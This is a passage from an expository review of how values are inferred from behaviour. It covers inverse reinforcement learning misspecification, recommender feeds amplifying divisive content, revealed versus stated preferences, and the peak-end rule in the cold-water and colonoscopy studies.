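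A more ambitious aim is to rank all possible policies correctly, including those that mix options at random. The only harmless error then is misjudging how noisy people's choices are. Extra noise shrinks all the estimated gaps in value by the same factor, as it did when the woman ordered lunch in a hurry, so the ranking stays the same. Any other departure from the assumed rule can make the ranking wrong. The assumption that people always choose optimally is the most fragile. Skalse and Abate proved that if this assumption is wrong in any way, even finding the best policy isn't guaranteed.

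None of the standard rules is safe if the modeller is wrong about how much the person discounts the future or about what her actions lead to. A man who chooses a weekend course over a two-year degree may think the degree is hardly any better, or he may think it is much better but care little about benefits two years away. Skalse and Abate were surprised by the result for discounting, because researchers often choose the discount rate more or less arbitrarily. However, the theorem is about exact agreement, and they expected a nearly correct discount rate to lead to nearly correct values.

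They also found that a model with the correct choice rule can still be wrong once the environment changes. Several sets of values can lead to the same behaviour under the present consequences of each action, but to different behaviour when those consequences change. A modeller could therefore have the right choice rule and predict current choices perfectly, yet give bad advice about a new railway line.

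### How large the errors can be

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, went on to measure the size of the errors. They used a distance between two sets of values that is zero only when both rank all policies in the same order. They concluded that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred values.

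Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) were more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They identified assumptions under which the error in the inferred values is at most proportional to the error in the choice rule. If those assumptions hold, halving the error in the choice rule also halves the upper limit on the error in the values, so research on how people make decisions should steadily improve value inference. They tested their theory on discrete and continuous control tasks, using simulated and human data.

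These conclusions are compatible because they rest on different assumptions and measures of error. Hong and colleagues assume that a single set of values fits the data best, but Skalse and Abate object that this is false in most real cases. Many of the results also require a technical condition, strong log-concavity, and Hong and colleagues leave open whether it usually holds.

Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by the ordinary distance between two lists of values. Doubling every value can produce a large distance without changing any preference. Values of 0.01 for tea and 0 for coffee are very close to values of 0 for tea and 0.01 for coffee, but they imply the opposite preference. A model with a small error by this measure can therefore recommend the wrong drink. The hopeful result still seems useful where a modeller can check its assumptions, but it isn't a general reason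 to expect small errors to have only small effects.

### Estimating values and mistakes together

A modeller can try to estimate the choice rule along with the values instead of assuming it. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) did this with three language models in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They used language models because they could instruct them to have particular priorities and then compare the estimates with the instructions. They wrote 23 personas with numerical targets. For example, one persona was to care only about the environment, and others were to care equally about money and the environment.

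Each language model played three games against a scripted partner whose strategy it knew. In one, the players chose how many tokens to contribute to a shared fund. In another, they contributed to avoid a possible loss, and in the third they drew on a common resource that could run out. Abels and colleagues estimated which weights on the player's own earnings, the partner's earnings, inequality and the environment best explained the choices. At the same time, they estimated how noisy the choices were, how much the player discounted later rounds, how often it looked only one round ahead, how strongly it tended to repeat its last action, and how often it chose completely at random.

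Different combinations of these parameters can explain the same choice. For example, a small contribution could come from a low weight on the partner's earnings or from poor planning. The method therefore estimates a range of combinations that fit the data. It also needs some assumptions that no data could supply. One is that β can't be negative, which rules out a player that pursues the opposite of its goals. Another is that the sizes of the weights on money, inequality and the environment add up to 1, because otherwise doubling all the weights and halving β would leave every prediction unchanged.

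The estimated weights broadly followed the instructions, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 in the three games, but individual weights could still be far off. The persona told to care only about the environment had a target weight of 1, and its average estimates in the three games were 0.99, 0.88 and 0.42. When the target weight on money was one third or one half, the average estimates were almost the same, at 0.47 and 0.48.

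The joint model predicted held-out choices better than a model that allowed for almost no decision errors. It also did better than a model with the weights fixed at their targets, even when Abels and colleagues re-estimated the decision errors for that model. This second result is hard to interpret. If the language models didn't follow their instructions exactly, the estimated weights may be closer to the truth than the targets are. But if the assumed choice rule is wrong, the wrong weights may predict better, as they did for the student who seemed to enjoy studying. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't uniquely separate preferences from decision-making.

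The researchers also tested each fitted model on the other two games. It generally predicted choices there at least as accurately as a model that assumed players pursued the instructed targets optimally. The joint model therefore seems to have captured something stable across the games. However, the researchers carried over the estimated decision errors as well as the weights, so it isn't clear how much the weights contributed to this success.

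### When criteria don't simply add up

Modellers can also be wrong about the form of people's values. They often assume that an overall judgement is a weighted sum of ratings on separate criteria, so that an extra star for cleanliness always adds the same amount. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) studied what happens when this assumption is false. They assumed only that a better rating on one criterion never lowers the overall score.

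They proved that a weighted sum can get the relative importance of the criteria wrong, even when there is no noise in the data. Suppose guests like a hotel only if it is both clean and quiet, so the two criteria matter equally. A dataset contains 30 reviews of clean but noisy hotels, 10 of quiet but dirty ones and 10 of hotels that are both clean and quiet. If hotels that guests like count as 1 and others as 0, the best-fitting weights are 0.14 for cleanliness and 0.43 for quiet. Quiet seems three times as important only because the dataset has three times as many reviews of clean but noisy hotels as of quiet but dirty ones.

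This model could still have perfect accuracy. Hotels that are both clean and quiet score 0.57 and no other hotel scores above 0.43, so a cutoff of 0.5 would separate the hotels guests liked from the ones they didn't. But a hotel owner who used the weights to decide what to spend money on would spend it on the wrong things.

More elaborate formulas don't always solve the problem. Kitch and Shah proved that for some preferences, even the best model that transforms the ratings and lets them interact has an error of the same order as random guessing. Their method fits a flexible function and pulls it towards a weighted sum only as far as this improves predictions on held-out data.

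They tested it on Tripadvisor reviews in which guests had rated hotels overall and on six criteria. Its squared prediction error was 8–12% lower than that of a weighted sum. Most of the remaining error was noise, so they also estimated the reducible error, which is the difference between a model's error and the lowest error that any function satisfying their assumption could achieve on the test reviews. The reducible error was 54–69% lower. For reviews from 2019, the weighted sum had a squared error of 0.245, of which 0.041 was reducible, while their model had an error of 0.217, of which 0.013 was reducible.

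Kitch and Shah suggest that a weighted sum may be good enough for predicting overall scores when the data are very noisy. The sum is a worse guide to what guests care about. When the other ratings were three stars, improving the service from one star to two raised the overall score considerably, while going from four stars to five made almost no difference. A weighted sum necessarily gives both improvements the same value.

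## Choices that do not express what a person values

The hotel guests in Kitch and Shah's data at least meant their ratings as judgements. People also act on impulse, out of habit or because they are tired, and they regret some of these actions even while doing them. If such lapses are regular enough, a preference model fitted to people's behaviour will learn to predict them correctly and will record them as preferences.

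*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary "smart pantry" that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. It reliably orders milk and finds some new foods that she likes. But she can't resist Doritos, and she used to limit how many she ate by keeping only a few small bags in the house. The pantry detects that she always finishes them, so it orders large bags, and then more large bags, until she is eating far more Doritos than she wants to.

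The pantry scores very well on predictive accuracy because she eats whatever Doritos it orders. Her old habit of buying small bags was also a choice, and it probably expressed her view of Doritos better than her eating did. Now that the pantry does the shopping, she no longer makes that choice, so it no longer appears in the data.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan call this an inversion problem. The modeller wants to know something about a person's mind, such as what she prefers, but can only infer it from her recorded behaviour. They compare this to sonar. A submarine's instruments measure how long a sound takes to return. To convert that time into a distance, the crew must also know how fast sound travels in water of that temperature, pressure and salinity, which they cannot learn by recording more echoes.

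They use "preferences" to mean what people would choose with more deliberation, and they concede that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. The pantry example makes the problem look easier than it usually is, because the reader already knows what the pantry's owner thinks about Doritos.

### Copying a tired radiologist

The same problem arises when developers automate an expert's work. With X-rays, for example, they rarely have an independent record of what was wrong with each patient, so they train a model to predict what a radiologist said about each image and test it on other images that radiologists have read. But radiologists get tired, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite research suggesting that their errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the beginning.

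Suppose a radiologist can spot a type of faint fracture when she is fresh, but she reads most of these X-rays late in the day and misses the fracture in 60 out of 100 X-rays that show it. On those 100 X-rays, a model that never reports the fracture will agree with her 60% of the time, while a model that always reports it will agree with her only 40% of the time, even though it gives the answer she would give when fresh. Testing on held-out data doesn't correct this, because those data include the same late readings.

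However, a model doesn't copy every mistake. If the radiologist missed the fracture 20% of the time when fresh and 25% of the time when tired, a model that always predicted her most likely reading would report the fracture every time, making it more reliable than she is. Prediction tends to remove occasional errors and preserve habitual ones. Baseball umpires, for example, call strikes over an area shorter and wider than the rectangle in the rule book. A model trained on their calls would learn the wrong shape no matter how many pitches were in its training data.

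### What more data can do

If the pantry's owner finishes an open bag of Doritos 95% of the time, more data on her evenings will bring the model's estimate closer to 95%, but it won't show whether she is glad that she finishes the bag. As with Bob's cigarettes, the theory that she values the Doritos and the theory that she can't stop herself predict the same behavior.

Comparing behaviours that involve different amounts of thought can help, as Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest. If people often click on a certain kind of article but seldom finish it, their clicks are probably a poor guide to what they want to read. But suppose users favour posts by people like themselves by 12 percentage points when they tap quickly and by 8 points when they respond more slowly. After careful thought, they might favour them by 4 points, by 8, or not at all. No amount of data on the quick and slower responses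 can settle this, because neither involves careful thought. The modeller also needs a psychological theory to estimate what users would favour after careful thought.

Surveys can partly show where people's choices differ from what they value. A platform can ask a small sample of users how they feel about different kinds of content, learn how their answers relate to their behaviour, and apply the result to everyone else. A partial correction can also be useful. For example, people click on the top search result partly because it is at the top. Researchers measured this effect by tracking people's eye movements, and search engineers now allow for it, although they know little else about what a searcher is thinking.

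Behaviour seems to reveal what people want more often than Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest when they say that they struggled to think of clear cases. They accept that automatic responses usually serve people well, especially in situations where people have had practice, and McFadden's commuters seem to be in such a situation. Behaviour on social media is less likely to reveal what people want, since they scroll quickly and a poor choice wastes only a few seconds. Social media is also where researchers have collected the most evidence.

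### Snap decisions on Facebook

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested whether algorithms inherit more bias from quick choices than from slow ones. They assume that the probability of a user engaging with a post by someone outside her own group is

P(engage) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u(1 − b)))

where u is the post's value to her and b is her bias, which grows when she chooses quickly. For posts by members of her own group, b drops out of the formula. Suppose two posts are each worth 1 to her. She engages with the one from her own group 73% of the time. If b is 0.5, she engages with the other one 62% of the time. A modeller who knew nothing about b and fitted an ordinary logit would predict both figures perfectly and conclude that the second post was worth 0.5 to her, half its true value. (The formula works only for posts she likes. If u is negative, the bias makes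 her more likely to engage.)

In a laboratory experiment, people chose between films that strangers had recommended. The researchers randomly gave each stranger a name that suggested either the participant's own group or a different one. Participants favoured films recommended by their own group, especially when the researchers rushed them. A recommender algorithm trained on the rushed choices was more biased than one trained on the unhurried choices. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, the bias was easier to detect in the algorithm's rankings than in the participants' choices.

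This can happen because predictions average out differences between posts that the algorithm can't observe, which makes a slight tendency in people's behaviour more consistent in the ranking. Suppose posts by a user's own group have click rates 1 percentage point higher on average. Other features that the algorithm can observe make click rates vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, and features it can't observe add variation with a standard deviation of 5 points. If we pick one post from each group at random, the own-group post has the higher click rate about 56% of the time. But the algorithm's predictions leave out the unobserved features, so it ranks the own-group post higher 76% of the time.

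Agan and colleagues then audited two Facebook algorithms in the United States and India. News Feed ranked posts from a user's friends and was trained on how people scroll and react. People You May Know ranked possible new friends and was trained on decisions about whom to befriend, which users said they made more deliberately. The researchers also asked users how much they wanted to see each post or connect with each person.

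News Feed tended to rank posts higher when users said they wanted them more. But among posts that users wanted equally, it ranked those by friends of another race lower in the United States and those by friends of another religion lower in India, where the study compared Hindus and Muslims. In the United States, the difference was large enough that own-group posts in the bottom quarter of users' preferences ranked nearly as high as other-group posts in the next quarter up. The researchers detected no bias in People You May Know.

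Agan and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that users were hiding a real preference for their own group when they answered the survey. Participants didn't know the study was about discrimination, and people with something to hide would presumably have hidden it in both surveys, yet a gap appeared only for News Feed. This argument is reasonable, but the comparison between the algorithms is weaker because, as the researchers acknowledge, they differ in many ways besides how much thought goes into the training data. Facebook has also changed, and *The Missing Link* reports that only 17% of the content there now comes from friends and other accounts that people follow.

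### Anger on Twitter

A platform might show people upsetting posts because its algorithm exploits their reflexes, or because they chose to follow upsetting accounts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tried to separate these causes in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2025) by comparing two versions of each person's Twitter feed. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked about each tweet, including whether the user wanted to see others like it.

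The tweets the algorithm selected were 0.47 standard deviations angrier and 0.24 standard deviations more hostile towards the reader's political opponents. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. Readers felt worse about their opponents after reading the algorithm's selection. They also reported feeling happier, angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected them to feel happier but less angry, sad or anxious, reasoning that a company wants its users to come back.

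Users nevertheless said they wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the recent ones by 0.18 standard deviations. So engagement was a bad guide to which political tweets people said they wanted, though not to what they wanted overall. An average over the whole feed would have hidden this. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm, and a company looking only at that measure would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

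The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study captured their feeds at a single moment. Some of them may also have enjoyed the angry tweets but not wanted to say so.

### Replies on X

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined which kinds of engagement cause the mismatch between users' values and their feeds on X (called Twitter until July 2023). The researchers recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024, and each completed a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and independence. The researchers used a language model to label the values that posts expressed, and estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the algorithm's "For You" feed.

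They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. Users' own values had an average correlation of 0.302 with the values expressed by the accounts they followed and −0.150 with the values that the algorithm amplified. But both Democrats and Republicans believed that the algorithm's choices agreed slightly with their values.

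The researchers also recorded what participants did on X over the next 24 hours:

| Correlation with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

In a second, preregistered study, the correlation for amplified values was again negative for Democrats, at −0.199, but slightly positive for Republicans, at 0.037.

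In the table, people's likes and reposts agreed with their values fairly well, but their replies did not. The table therefore doesn't support the broader claim in Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* that people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Epstein and colleagues suggest that users, especially Democrats, reply to posts that offend them, and that the algorithm then shows them more such posts. Under the weights that X published in 2023, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. If Epstein and colleagues are right, this counts against the idea that slower behaviour is a better guide to what people want, because a reply takes more thought than a like but may express disagreement with the post.

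The evidence for this explanation is thin. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 of the 961 events the researchers could analyse, and they say the mechanism still needs a causal test. Some of the negative correlation may also have a simpler explanation. The algorithm demoted posts about caring and amplified posts about tradition and obeying rules. Most people rank caring near the top of their values, so demoting it for everyone would conflict with most users' values even without misinterpreting any replies.

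Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave some support for the explanation in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He said that the part of the system that predicts replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", and that the company knew it. He also said that X had recently made a predicted reply count 15 times as much if the post came from a friend, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The system may have been predicting angry replies very accurately all along, and the fix Bier described changed how much predicted replies counted.

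### Which choices to discard

Economists have a similar problem when they use choices to judge whether a policy makes people better off. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues point out in *Human bias in algorithm design* that employees save more for retirement when the deductions come out of future pay rises than out of current pay. An algorithm trained on choices under the first arrangement would infer that people want to save a lot, and one trained on choices under the second would infer that they want to save little. Each could predict choices well under the arrangement it was trained on.

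In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to handle such conflicts. They record each choice together with the conditions in which the person made it, such as which option was the default. They say that A is better than B for someone if she never chooses B when A is available, whatever the conditions. If she chooses A under some conditions and B under others, the economist should leave the two unranked.

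This rule is cautious and often leaves many options unranked. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow economists to discard a choice if there is independent evidence that the person misperceived her options or processed information about them badly, but not merely because they disapprove of it. In one of their examples, American visitors to Britain look left, as they would at home, and step in front of cars coming from the right. Stepping out does not show that they wanted to be hit, because they had not seen the cars.

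Discarding choices can greatly change a model's score. Suppose a woman had both a small and a large bag of Doritos at home on 20 evenings and opened the large one every time. On five shopping trips, she bought the small bag although the shop also had the large one. A model that ranks the small bag first predicts 20% of these 25 choices correctly, and one that ranks the large bag first predicts 80%. If the evenings are discarded, the first model scores 100% and the second scores 0%.

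But it is unclear whether Bernheim and Rangel's test would discard the woman's evening choices. She knows exactly what is in the bag and what it will do to her waistline, so any mistake she is making is different from the tourist's. Unless there is evidence that the sight of the bag distorts her thinking, both sets of choices count and the two bags remain unranked.

In *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (2008), John Beshears, James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian distinguish revealed preferences from "normative preferences", which represent a person's actual interests. They argue that the two are more likely to differ when people passively accept a default, when the options are complicated, when people have little experience of the choice, when somebody is marketing to them, and when the costs and benefits arrive at different times.

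By this list, a commuter's daily choice between the train and the car is fairly good evidence of what she values, but her choice of pension is poor evidence because she probably made it once, from a complicated menu, decades before she would need the money. A model could predict both choices equally accurately, and a modeller would still have good reason to trust its valuations only for the commute. None of these signs proves that a particular choice is wrong, since many people accept a default because it suits them. Beshears and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of evidence, including what people choose when they have to decide actively, what they settle on after long experience, and what they say they want.

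### Is there a true preference underneath?

In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued that behavioural economists tend to treat a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent. This inner agent is supposed to have a consistent set of preferences, which the person's mistakes distort and an economist could recover.

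They discuss a cafeteria where customers tend to take whichever food is displayed most prominently. Suppose a customer takes cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is at the front. An economist who wants to know his true preference might ask what he would choose with unlimited attention, memory and reasoning ability. But he may already know that both desserts are there and what each would do for his health and his mood. He feels more like cake when the cake is at the front. His reasoning contains no mistake to correct, so better reasoning needn't make him choose the same dessert every time.

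This is a strong objection to any model that gives the cake and the fruit one fixed value each and treats every choice that departs from those values as an error. It is less damaging to Bernheim and Rangel, whose approach does not assume an inner agent. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), Bernheim counts a choice as a mistake only if the person misunderstood her options and would have chosen differently had she understood them. By this definition, the tourist in London made a mistake, and Lonnie would make one if he drank the milk. Judging these cases requires knowing only what each person would do with one false belief corrected, not a complete set of hidden preferences. The cafeteria customer misunderstood nothing, so the two desserts remain unranked.

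The reply works, but it justifies less than many modellers would like. It supports correcting a choice based on a definite misunderstanding, but not assigning a single number to every option, as a preference model normally does. It also helps little with the Doritos example, because the woman understands her options both in the shop and on the sofa, yet wants different things in each place. A modeller who favours what she wants in the shop is judging which of her wishes should count, and should state that judgement openly.

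### Asking people for their reasons

Morewedge and colleagues warn that asking people what they want can't simply replace observing their behaviour, even when that behaviour is misleading. People usually know the result of an intuitive judgement, such as "those nachos are better", but often don't know how they reached it. So they may be able to say which of two things they prefer but be wrong about why.

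Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, tested how well people know the reasons for their own choices. They had the language model GPT-5 write 16 scenarios about a project manager who has to answer an email, and checked each one themselves. The scenarios varied in how urgent the email was, how much effort the reply would take, how important the sender was and whether the request was routine. Fifty people each made 15 comparisons, choosing which email they would rather have an AI system draft a reply to. Afterwards they ranked the four factors by importance.

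On average, they ranked urgency first. But the values that a Bradley–Terry model assigned to the scenarios had a correlation of about zero with urgency and 0.597 with effort. Lai and colleagues then compared three sets of fixed weights as predictors of the 750 choices:

| Source of the weights | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Type of request | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' rankings | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
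| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| Participants' choices | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

Lai and colleagues conclude that what users say misleads designers and that systems should learn from behaviour. Their results are weaker than this suggests. Participants ranked urgency only just ahead of effort, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18, but the researchers weighted urgency at 40% and effort at 30%. The weights in the bottom row were derived from the same choices they were used to predict, which gave them an advantage. Even so, they predicted only 27 more of the 750 choices correctly than the participants' rankings did.

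Urgency may also have affected participants' choices in opposite directions, depending on the request. They seemed to want help with urgent emails when the request was routine but not when it was unfamiliar, perhaps because they didn't trust an AI system with something new and had no time to check its work. These effects would cancel out on average, leaving a correlation near zero even though a participant who said that urgency affected her choices would be right. However, the pattern wasn't statistically significant, and accounting for combinations of urgency and familiarity didn't improve the predictions.

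The study also treats people's choices as the truth and checks their rankings against them. This suits predicting when people will accept help, but it can't show whether they would be better off with help on urgent emails, as they said, or on laborious ones, as they chose.

### Asking people for a verdict

Milli and colleagues asked participants how much they wanted to see each tweet, but not why. They also used the answers to work out what a feed based on stated preferences would look like, keeping the ten tweets each user most wanted to see from the roughly 20 she had judged. These feeds were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, and made readers happier.

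However, almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Milli and colleagues conclude that ranking by stated preferences might reinforce what people already believe. On Facebook, by contrast, users' stated preferences were less biased towards their own group than the feed was. This may be because people see favouring their own race as something to overcome, but favouring their own party as a considered position. If so, more reflection would not remove the party bias.

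Users may have had few civil tweets from the other side to approve, because they had only 20 tweets to choose from and an algorithm that favours hostile content picked about half of them. Epstein told 404 Media that designers should be wary of "value echo chambers" in feeds ranked by users' values, although he speculated that many people do want to see a diverse range of content.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, found some evidence that choices can fail to express what a person values. They gave young American adults one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. The participants then distributed ten coins among eight similar posts to show what they would want in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources, but did not engage with them significantly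 more.

Twenty participants then built a news feed from 15 posts for an imaginary activist, undecided voter or young conservative. Their feeds put more trustworthy sources near the top than a feed ranked by engagement did. The mix of political views was similar, so in this case stated preferences didn't produce an echo chamber.

The study can't show how common the gap between coins and clicks is. Kim and colleagues excluded the four people who didn't have one, since they wanted to interview people who did. They also set a generous threshold, counting anyone who engaged with a low-quality post after giving that kind of content one coin or none. Someone who spread ten coins as evenly as possible over eight posts would give six of them a single coin.

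Stated values can also be hard to act on. Two of the twenty participants wanted to build trustworthy, educational feeds but didn't know which news sources were reliable, and ended up with feeds much like the engagement-based one. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, users set sliders for the values they wanted in their own feeds. They recognised the resulting feed 72.6% of the time when they used one slider, but only 61.5% of the time when they used several, which is still better than chance. If people can barely tell a feed built to their specifications from another one, they will have trouble noticing when they have specified the wrong thing.

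The two studies of political content may disagree because they asked different questions. Milli's participants judged individual tweets for themselves, while Kim's participants designed a whole feed for somebody else, and several said that a young person ought to see both sides. A person could sincerely believe that a good feed includes her opponents' views and still answer "no" to each of their tweets. Both answers are stated preferences, and a model fitted to one would predict the other poorly.

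Milli and colleagues also tried a compromise that put less hostile tweets first when a user had rated several equally, instead of ordering them at random. This greatly reduced hostility towards opponents without showing people more tweets from their own side. The rule doesn't override users' ratings, since it applies only to ties. But the researchers chose the tie-breaker, and users might have chosen a different one.

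## Choice, forecast and later experience

Researchers can check a model fitted to people's choices by asking them what they want, or by measuring how an outcome feels while it is happening. The man with amnesia is indifferent between his two toasters, so his choices don't reveal that one of them shocks him. But anyone who saw him gasp and snatch his hand away would know which toaster was worse. Kahneman and colleagues argue that researchers can measure experienced utility separately from choice, and test whether people choose what feels best. An economist who infers all values from choices can't run this test, because the economist counts whatever a person chooses as what that person values most.

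### Adding up moments

The starting point in *Back to Bentham?* is instant utility, which is how good or bad a single moment feels. People can report it by moving a knob during an experiment, or a beeper can prompt them for a rating several times a day. Zero means that the moment feels neither good nor bad. The total utility of an episode is the area under the curve of these ratings:

total utility = ∫ u(t) dt

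where u(t) is the instant utility at time t. Ten minutes at −3 give a total of −30, and so do five minutes at −6.

Kahneman and colleagues derive a slightly more general formula from three assumptions. They assume that adding a neutral period to an episode leaves its total utility unchanged, that making a moment feel better never lowers the total, and that replacing one part of an episode with a better part improves the whole, regardless of what comes before or after. Given a technical condition about continuity, these assumptions hold if and only if total utility ranks episodes by the integral of v(u(t)), where v is a function that never decreases and v(0) is 0. The formula includes v because ratings may show only which moments are worse, not by how much. If −6 feels three times as bad as −3, then five minutes at −6 are worse than ten minutes at −3. Adding the ratings directly also requires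 assuming that a one-point difference means the same everywhere on the scale.

On this theory, duration matters so much that an hour of pleasure can outweigh ten hours of pain only if the pleasure is more than ten times as intense. The order of the moments doesn't matter once each has been rated. A long walk is less fun after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a desk, but Kahneman and colleagues answer that the tiredness already lowers the ratings during the walk, so it doesn't need to be counted again.

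Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, finds two assumptions the most philosophically questionable: that moments can be added together and that their timing doesn't matter. He also doubts that the zero point stays fixed. If a woman becomes rich enough to eat caviar, tuna may please her less than before, and what she calls neutral may have changed too. Kahneman and colleagues think that different things can cause a neutral feeling at different times but that the feeling itself is constant. This is probably a safe assumption within a one-hour experiment, but less so over a decade.

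### Preferring more pain

When people look back on an episode, their judgements seem to be closer to the average of its worst and last moments than to the sum of all its moments. This pattern is called the peak-end rule. In an early test, people read discomfort ratings that someone had supposedly given every five minutes during an unpleasant experience, such as listening to a loud drill. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it contained five more minutes of discomfort. If each rating stands for five minutes, the longer series has a higher total than the shorter one (95 versus 75) but a lower average of the worst and last ratings (6 versus 8).

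The same pattern appears when people judge their own experiences. In another experiment, participants watched short films, including scenes of coral reefs and an amputation, and rated how they felt throughout. The average of their peak and final ratings correlated at 0.77 with remembered pleasure for the pleasant films and 0.69 with remembered displeasure for the unpleasant ones. Some versions of the films lasted about 45 seconds and others about two minutes, but after controlling for this average, the researchers found almost no correlation between a film's length and how people remembered it, a result known as duration neglect.

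Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested whether adding a less painful ending to a painful experience affects choices. They asked 32 male students to hold a hand in painfully cold water in two trials. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The long trial began the same way but continued for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15°C, which still hurt, though usually less. Half of the students did the short trial first. On a scale from 0 to 14, average discomfort after 60 seconds was 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one. It fell by 2.65 points during the extra 30 seconds.

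The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. The long trial contained all the pain of the short one and more, yet 22 of the 32 students chose it. These included 17 of the 21 whose discomfort had fallen by at least two points, but only five of the other 11. This fits the peak-end rule, because the long trial ended better only for students who felt the water getting less painful.

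Most students knew which trial had been longer. After choosing, one compared the durations and muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." Kahneman and colleagues found no sign that the students had accepted extra pain to have a better memory of the trial. They also doubt that any student would have kept a hand in the water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds.

If a modeller fits the Bradley–Terry formula to these 32 choices, the long trial gets a value ln(22/10) = 0.79 higher than the short one. The researchers repeated the experiment with 37 new participants, who can serve as held-out data. Of these, 24 chose the long trial, so the model would predict 65% of their choices correctly. A model that valued each trial by the pain it caused would always predict the short trial and be right 35% of the time. But using the more accurate model to pick the next participant's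 trial would keep his hand in the water for an extra 30 seconds.

### Colonoscopies and holidays

Colonoscopy patients also seem to neglect duration. In a Toronto study, patients rated their pain every minute during procedures that lasted 4 to 69 minutes. Their later judgement of the whole procedure correlated at 0.67 with the peak-end average and at only 0.03 with its duration.

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tried to improve patients' memories of the procedure. They randomly assigned 682 patients to a normal colonoscopy or one with a gentler ending, in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Patients given the gentler ending reported less pain in the final minutes (an average of 1.7 out of 10, compared with 2.5) and later rated their total discomfort lower (4.4, compared with 4.9).

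Over a median of 5.3 years, 53% of the patients with the gentler ending and 48% of the others returned for another colonoscopy. The difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for patients' medical history, the reason for the procedure and its findings. Patients' memory of the procedure was more clearly linked to whether they returned. Among those who had ranked the colonoscopy as the worst of eight unpleasant experiences, 45% returned, compared with 64% of those who had ranked it as the least bad. The pain patients reported during the procedure did not significantly predict whether they returned.

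The trial is weaker evidence than the cold-water study that people will choose more pain. The gentler ending added so little pain that average pain multiplied by average duration was about 97 for the longer procedure and 99 for the other. Patients' later ratings also didn't depend only on peaks and endings, since they correlated more strongly with average pain (0.56) than with pain at the worst moment (0.44) or in the final minutes (0.33). The correlation with duration was 0.10, so patients seem to have remembered the intensity fairly well and mostly ignored the duration. A patient who returned for another colonoscopy because she remembered less pain may also have benefited greatly, since the procedure can find cancer early.

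Cold water and colonoscopies are brief, unpleasant experiences that people seldom choose between. Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues (2003), in *What to Do on Spring Break?*, followed 41 students through a holiday they had planned themselves. The students predicted how much they would enjoy it, then carried small computers that beeped seven times a day to prompt them to record how they felt. Four weeks after the holiday they rated it from memory, and about a week later they said whether they would take the same trip again.

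The students predicted and remembered more positive emotion, and more negative emotion, than they reported during the trip. Wirtz and colleagues suggest that people forget how much of a holiday is neutral, such as waiting for a bus. Students who had enjoyed the trip more at the time were more likely to want to repeat it. But when the researchers analysed predictions, ratings during the trip and memories together, only memories predicted the wish to go again. This held even though the average of dozens of ratings during the trip was a more reliable measure than a single questionnaire.

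With 41 students, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of how they felt during the trip. It also recorded whether students said they wanted to repeat the trip, not whether they booked one. Still, it supports the colonoscopy finding that people return to what they remember liking. A travel company trying to predict repeat bookings would learn more from ratings collected a month after the trip than from ratings collected during it, though it would need the earlier ratings to find out which trips people enjoyed most at the time.

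### How forecasts go wrong

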